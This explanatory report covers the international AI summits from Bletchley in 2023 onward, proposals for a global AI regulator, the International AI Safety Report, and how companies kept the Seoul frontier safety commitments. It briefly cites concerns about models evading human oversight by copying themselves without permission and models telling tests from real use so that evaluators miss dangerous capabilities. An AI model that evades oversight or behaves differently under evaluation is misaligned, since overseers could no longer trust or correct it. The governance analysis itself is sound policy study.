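# The AI summit series and the idea of a global AI regulator

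## What the summits are, and what a global regulator would be

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Each summit so far has produced a declaration or joint statement, none of them legally binding. A global AI regulator would be a single international body that could set rules for AI, check whether states and companies follow them, and respond when they do not. No such body exists. By December 2026, more than twenty governments had asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution for AI, but neither the United States nor China had joined them.

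### Norms, soft law, treaties and regulators

Governments have several ways of shaping behaviour across borders, and aviation safety has examples of most of them. The loosest is a norm, a shared expectation about how states or companies should act, whether or not any law enforces it. Airlines tend not to advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. A carrier that did so soon after a rival's crash would damage its reputation in the industry, but it probably wouldn't be fined.

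Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that carry no legal penalty. For example, governments have set a goal through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, of no deaths on commercial flights by 2030 and beyond, but no court will hear a case against a country that misses it.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), obliges its parties to bring their national rules as close as they can to common standards, such as those on airworthiness and pilots' licences, and to tell ICAO where their rules differ.

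A regulator can act against a particular company or product. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, national authorities grounded the type in March 2019. China's acted first, and the American one followed two days later. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could not have grounded the plane, because it writes standards and audits how well countries supervise their own airlines but has no such power. So even aviation, which people often cite as a success of global rule-making, has no global regulator in the full sense, only a treaty, a standard-setter and many national regulators.

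The summit declarations are soft law, and their drafters have taken care to keep them non-binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The EU's member states approved the Paris statement of 2025 under the heading "NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), they finished voting on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Soft law can still become binding, because legislators sometimes copy voluntary promises into statute. A company that has already made such a promise in public will find it harder to object.

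### Frontier models, and why borders do not contain them

Much of the summits' early work concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley agreed on a relative definition of the frontier. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and narrower systems that could cause similar harm. This definition moves with the technology, and a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is now far behind it. A relative definition suits a political declaration, but it would be a problem for a regulator, which has to be able to tell a company on a particular day whether the rules apply to its model.

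In the same text the governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" without explaining why. One reason is that a company in one country can sell access to its model over the internet to users in nearly all the others. Another is that if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), anyone can copy them and no government can recall the copies.

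The harms also cross borders. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 singled out models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). An outbreak that began with such help would not stay within the developer's home country.

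Many AI harms are local. A biased hiring tool, for example, harms applicants where an employer uses it, and ordinary national law can deal with that. Frontier models are harder to regulate because most of the companies that build them are in the United States and China. Other governments can regulate what those companies sell in their markets, as the EU does, but have little say over what they build or release elsewhere.

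### Five jobs an international body could do

People who call for "an international body for AI" often have different institutions in mind. The jobs such a body might do are best considered separately, because no institution has to do all of them and governments will accept some far more readily than others.

1. Assess the science. A body of experts gathers the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and reports to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate, and leaves the choice of policy to others.
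2. Set standards. The body writes common rules or technical specifications, such as the tests a developer should run before releasing a model. This is ICAO's main work.
3. Verify. Someone other than the party concerned checks whether that party is keeping its commitments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to check that states have not diverted material to weapons.
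4. Enforce. The body answers a breach with a penalty, a loss of market access or an order to stop. International organisations seldom have this power themselves. The World Trade Organization, for one, can authorise an injured member to retaliate against another's trade, but the member has to do the retaliating.
5. Share benefits. Countries without an AI industry get help with access to models, computing power or training. The IAEA has a version of this job as well: it helps states use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and that help is part of the bargain under which most of them accept inspection.

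A global AI regulator would have to set standards, verify compliance with them and enforce them. An organisation that only assessed the science or shared the benefits of AI might be valuable, but it would not be a regulator. The three tasks also depend on each other. Inspectors can verify compliance only if a standard is precise enough for them to identify a violation, and a penalty will look politically motivated unless the evidence for it convinces states with no stake in the dispute.

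The summits have mostly taken on the easier items on the list. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to exchange test methods and data on AI safety. In New Delhi, governments took note of a charter on wider access to AI resources. No summit text gives anyone the power to inspect or punish a developer.

### The summits from 2023 to 2028

| Date | Host | Official name | Main outcome document | Signatories |
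|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
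| 19–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Still to come | – |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet announced | Still to come | – |

The Geneva dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which counts the meeting as the fifth in the series. The Emirati summit is less certain. Swissinfo reported that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, said in New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, but the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* treats this announcement as unconfirmed.

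"Signatories" is a loose word here, because the Bletchley text lists "the countries represented" and the New Delhi list is one of endorsers. The totals also depend on who counted and when. For Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 countries, but Climate Action reported 61. For New Delhi, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 countries and organisations the day after the summit closed. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, the last of which is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The extra names were presumably added late, as New Zealand's was after Bletchley.

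### Who runs the series

No one runs the summit series as a whole, and it has no charter, permanent secretariat or membership rules. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, neither of the Seoul texts, and then the Paris and New Delhi declarations. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi but not the one from Paris. Joining one declaration creates no duty to join the next, so a government can decide on each separately. No standing office collects reports on what became of earlier promises.

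Countries in effect volunteer to host the summits. On 28 January 2026, Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed in a press release, *AI Summit 2027*, that it wanted to hold a summit and had the money for it, but left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi. Three weeks later, Parmelin announced there that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics, investors and human rights groups, complains that this process is opaque and that civil society cannot plan around it. The summit's format, date and scope were still undecided when Swiss officials later spoke at one of the coalition's online consultations, which it describes in *Collective Stewardship*.

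The host country sets the summit's agenda. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss cabinet chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in August 2026, along with two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy use of AI. It put Fabiola Gianotti, who headed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of preparations, and estimated that the main event would cost about CHF 6 million. In February, Parmelin had said he expected Geneva to concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports. The August announcement does not mention international law. Because the summits have no charter, Switzerland could change the emphasis without anyone's consent.

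Earlier hosts also chose their own focus. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* lists existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. ("Existential" is Digital Watch's word; the Bletchley governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".) The official names also changed, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council argues that the host's commitment, resources and priorities decide whether a summit succeeds and how far the guests go along with it. Safety has had to compete with other aims as the guest list has grown. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) blames overcrowding for weakening the main track in New Delhi.

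The summits have some continuity, though it rests on habit. Hosts tend to work in pairs. The United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting its own, India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and Switzerland has said it will work with the United Arab Emirates on the Geneva summit. France also drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the summits had grown from ad hoc gatherings into a more structured, recurring process.

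The series can fairly be called "recurring", though the gaps between summits are growing. About six months separated the first two, then nine, then twelve, and sixteen will have passed between New Delhi and Geneva. Whether the series is "structured" is more doubtful. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025) treated hosting, the secretariat, the choice of participants, the agenda and the frequency of meetings as still needing design. A follow-up from the Oxford Martin School, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, found that the series still depended on informal arrangements and an ad hoc secretariat, and again argued for a durable one.

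### The OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

Three older institutions also write rules or principles for AI, and they differ a good deal in who belongs and what they can do.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has about forty members, most of them rich democracies. China is not a member. The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but it works mainly through research, peer review and recommendations. Its AI principles are a recommendation.

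The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty and no legal powers, so it produces joint statements and voluntary codes.

The United Nations has 193 member states, including every country where a leading AI developer is based. Its General Assembly can only recommend action. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them.

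The summits have not tried to replace any of the three. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders promised to work with all of them, as well as the G20 and the Council of Europe. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies that deal with the same subject, with none in charge of the others.

A government that wants firmer rules for AI can try to build them with a like-minded coalition, a limited group of states that agree on aims and act without waiting for the rest. One question is whether such a group can set norms for states and companies outside it. If it cannot, the alternative is a single global regulator with authority over everyone. That raises two further questions: what stands in the way of creating one, and how it would fit with the OECD, the G7 and the UN.

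## Bletchley Park 2023: governments agree on a statement of risk

Five months before the Bletchley summit, the British government was considering a body much closer to a global regulator than anything it proposed at the summit. In early June 2023 The Times reported that Downing Street might set up a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, according to Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, soon took a three-part plan to Washington for an autumn summit, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported that President Biden said the United States was looking to Britain to "lead the effort" on regulating AI.

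Sunak made the offer in public on 12 June, when he said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home. *Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, an Independent article based on advance extracts, had already described Britain as a potential home for a global regulator. But the speech contained no plan for one. Sunak announced a summit, £100 million for an expert taskforce, and a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

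By late October, Sunak's proposals no longer included the watchdog. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed three measures, none with the power to give companies orders: an international statement on the risks, a panel of experts to report on the science, and a national AI Safety Institute that would share its work with other countries.

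Sunak also said in October that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework", since nobody else was then testing their models for safety. But he did not propose a law that would let the new institute demand access to models. The institute would rely on what he called "privileged access", which the companies had granted voluntarily and could presumably withdraw.

### The Bletchley Declaration

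The governments published their declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The 28 signatory countries included the United States, China, India, Japan, the largest EU economies, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Some people had wanted Sunak to leave China out, and others had expected it to refuse any agreement. "Both were wrong," he said in his speech (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He defended the invitation by arguing that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers.

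The statement published by the UK government describes two main ways frontier models could cause serious harm. People could deliberately misuse them, or the models could behave in ways their developers did not intend, which the governments called "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They wrote that part of the problem was that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

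The United States and China both accepted the declaration's point about control. A week earlier, Sunak had told the British public not to lose sleep over the possibility of humanity losing control of AI, and had acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. The declaration's wording is much milder than his remarks, but it made whether advanced AI can be controlled a subject that governments could discuss officially.

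The governments also mentioned bias, privacy, fairness and transparency, and called all of these "critically important". But the work programme at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk. Under it, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies in response.

The declaration left those policies almost entirely to each state. Governments could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice, while "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times. The governments said that developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. The declaration names no unacceptable capability and no test that a model must pass. The only date in it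 is 2024, for the governments' promised next meeting. The United States and China could therefore sign it without changing any rules at home, which helps to explain why both did.

### A narrower agreement on testing

On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They were joined by eight American companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), London-based Google DeepMind and Paris-based Mistral AI. No Chinese official or company took part.

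The group agreed that someone outside the company that develops a frontier model should evaluate it, before and after release, for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety or seriously harm society. The government of the country where the company develops the model would ensure this under its own laws. It would share the results, if it could do so safely, with other countries where people would use the model. Since most of the companies were American, most of this work would fall to the United States. Countries that only used the models were still responsible for protecting their citizens.

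Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test models before their release. In the more cautious written version, governments "recognise their increasing role" in outside evaluations and plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Nobody specified what would happen if a company refused a test or a model failed one.

The summit therefore produced a broad statement that included China and a narrower testing arrangement that did not. Sunak described the governments in the testing group as "like-minded", and the group is an early example of such a coalition in AI. Testing was harder to share than a statement of risk because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid produces information that governments would not want to give a rival.

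The testing agreement needed public bodies that could test the models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the summit. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and within a year both belonged to an international network. The British government told Parliament that its officials had also encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Companies made more formal promises in Seoul six months later.

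By 2026 the American government was intervening before some releases. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Both cases fit the principle that a developer's home government should take the lead. But the American government acted on its own authority, without needing the Bletchley agreement, and other governments had no formal say in either decision.

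The tests have also become harder to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the summit's most lasting product. Sunak had proposed a "State of AI Science" report, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and every country at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts for it. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work.

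Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The writers may not recommend policies.

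The IPCC gives governments much more control. They approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later, but a full cycle of reports takes years. Bengio's team can publish every year because no government can block a sentence. However, a government that dislikes the result can more easily disown it.

More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read the early chapters, then the advisory panel and a group of senior researchers comment on a full draft, as do reviewers from companies and civil society. In 2026 the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the report assesses products made by some of its reviewers. The writers decide which comments to accept. Staff at the British institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, so the project still depends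 heavily on Britain, which started it.

An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before Paris. A hundred experts contributed to the full edition, including nominees of 33 countries and international organisations, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A yearly report soon proved too slow, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained the decision to add shorter updates. Two came out before the second full edition in February 2026. According to that edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The best models of late 2026 can complete much longer ones.

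Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on the frontier and wanted to complement the broader work of the UN's new scientific panel. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

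The more serious change is the loss of American support. The first advisory panel had members from both the United States and China, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition still lists China among the countries and organisations with nominees, but not the United States. Bengio has said that the Americans commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. Their reasons are unclear. The report could go ahead without them, but it was meant to give governments a shared account of the risks, and the government with jurisdiction over the most frontier developers no longer endorses that account.

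There is some evidence that governments pay attention to the report. Panel members are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's membership list. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings for Australians and names the country's panel member. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the latest edition. At the New Delhi summit, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of the British institute publicly discussed the report with Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

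All this is evidence that the report circulated, but it doesn't show that any government changed a law or a decision because of it. Such influence would be hard to trace. Because the report makes no recommendations, a government can ignore it without rejecting any. Bengio complained in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and said this left the matter "in the hands of the policymakers".

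### Was a statement of risk enough?

Critics objected to the guest list and the outcome. The 28 countries at Bletchley were about a seventh of the UN's membership, and only three of them (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were in sub-Saharan Africa. The Atlantic Council puts attendance at just over 150 officials, executives and academics. Shortly before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the people AI would affect most while including large technology companies. The testing group was even smaller and included the companies whose models were to be tested.

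Firm rules might have made a small meeting easier to defend, but governments and companies avoided binding regulation at both Bletchley and Seoul, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* points out. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had already criticized the reasoning behind this. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called the claim that we do not understand AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years studying how these systems work and how to reduce their social and ethical risks.

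Sunak's answer was that governments did not yet have a shared understanding of the risks, and without one they could not hope to work together on them. As an account of what was possible in November 2023, this seems right to me​​​​​​​

States cannot negotiate limits on a danger that some of them do not recognise, and China was unlikely to sign anything more demanding at a first meeting.

Sunak's answer is weaker as a reason to keep waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Sunak's argument covers only the danger of acting too early. The governments at Bletchley also did not say how much shared understanding would justify firmer rules, so any of them could keep asking for more.

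Britain's G20 presidency gives it another chance to seek such rules. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges the government to use the presidency to secure global safeguards against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and warns that it will need the support of both the United States and China.

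## Seoul 2024: companies make safety commitments

Four leading developers voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A month later, South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to more detailed promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By the following summit, in Paris, each company would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

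The two host governments were in effect asking the rest of the industry to adopt the kind of safety policy that three leading companies already had. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, which proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes these three frameworks as an inspiration for the commitments.

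### What the companies promised

The copy of the commitments in the AGORA policy archive, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four lay out a procedure. Suppose a company is training a model that may turn out to be very good at biology.

1. Assess the risk. The company examines the model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It might test whether the model can help someone without specialist training to make a dangerous virus.
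2. Set a threshold. The company decides what level of risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it chose that level. In this case the threshold might be a model that gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The company also monitors how close its model is to the threshold.
3. Plan the safeguards. The company says how it will keep the risk within the threshold. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, and guard the weights more closely against theft.
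4. Stop if the safeguards are not enough. The company continues to develop or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the other four paragraphs, the companies promise to keep improving these methods, to assign responsibility for them internally, to publish how they carry them out, and to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". They can withhold details that would increase the risk or give away trade secrets, but they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

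The promise to stop is the most demanding one in the text, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its home government has a say in the threshold only "as appropriate". The companies also reserved the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. A company can therefore loosen its threshold without clearly breaking its promise. Ministers at Seoul talked of jointly identifying thresholds for severe risk, which would have limited this freedom, but governments adopted none in Paris.

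### Who signed

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

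The companies' agreement therefore extended to China, unlike the governments' texts from Seoul, but it left out DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that its language closely resembled that of the Seoul agreement, including a promise to test models for severe threats. This suggests that Chinese companies were following the international discussion, but it doesn't show that they copied the Seoul text, and they made no promise in it to the British or South Korean governments.

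### How many companies kept the promise to publish

The deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. A month later, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. Six companies (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists both among the eight signatories that failed to meet the commitment.

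The deadline seems to have had some effect. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the UK government commissioned, so they must have come out in the ten weeks or so before METR's March count. Some of the companies may also have been preparing for new EU rules. The British institute had tried to make the task easier by providing guidance. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, explains how to identify risks, reduce them and decide who is responsible.

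In December 2025, METR's list still had twelve frameworks, and the same six companies were missing. Evidence collected up to June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) showed that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework, sixteen months after the deadline.

### What the frameworks contain

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but the contents matter more. The simplest test is whether they include the steps agreed at Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), fewer than a third of the signatories, had all three.

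The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It concluded that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment in public, and gave six of them an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, produced a more detailed review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0 to 100%, and two others checked them for consistency.

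Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. Many of the criteria, such as having an executive in charge of risk, go well beyond what the companies promised, and SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational. A young industry could be expected to do badly on it. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal just by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

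The review also relied on what the frameworks say, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer included these thresholds.

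For the July 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, seven outside experts graded nine companies on public documents, test results, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk, so they may well be stricter than other experts. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That objection to the grade is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised.

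### Why the promise to stop has weakened

The most serious finding in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then.

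Companies can defend such conditions by arguing that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the danger remains and the careful developer has less influence over it. But if every company makes its safeguards depend on the others, one company's lower standards give all the rest a reason to lower theirs. The promise to stop in the Seoul text has no exception for competition, so the newer pledges are weaker than what the companies signed. The companies could reply that the same text lets them change their approach if they explain why, but Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions in 2025 that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

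### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

The table below compares the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments with Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a useful case because it is among the stronger company frameworks. The comparison uses passages and summaries from METR and evidence on OpenAI's practice from the Future of Life Institute.

| Seoul commitment | OpenAI's framework and practice | Match |
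|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. | Good before release, weaker for internal use |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. | Good, though the thresholds are hard to measure |
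| III. Say which safeguards will keep risk within them | A "High" model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A "Critical" one needs safeguards against misuse and other harms during development too. | Good |
| IV. Stop if safeguards are not enough | OpenAI will not release a "High" model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But it can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. | Partial |
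| V. Keep improving the methods | Version 2 replaced an earlier "beta" framework. The revision also gave OpenAI more room to respond to competitors. | Mixed |
| VI. Assign responsibility internally | A Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of each threat. The company's leaders can override the group. | Good on paper, but with little independence |
| VII. Inform the public and share more with governments | The framework is public, and OpenAI reports regularly on misuse of its models. It told the institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. | Partial |
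| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | OpenAI discloses its work with outside testers, and offers some of them payment. | Good, since the paragraph requires only an explanation |

OpenAI follows the Seoul procedure closely until doing so would be expensive. It has thresholds, tests and planned safeguards, but its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety, and the company can change its requirements in response to a rival's conduct. Neither decision needs outside approval. The Seoul text doesn't prohibit this, so a framework can match most of it and still leave the final decision to the people who have most to gain from a release.

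### From voluntary promise to law

The EU and California have since written frameworks of this kind into law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which for now means models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act requires these companies to assess and reduce such risks but is vague about how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties.

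Signatories of the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a "safety and security framework". The framework must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. This is more exact than the equivalent paragraph from Seoul. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral has never published a framework of this kind, but it may now have to give one to the AI Office.

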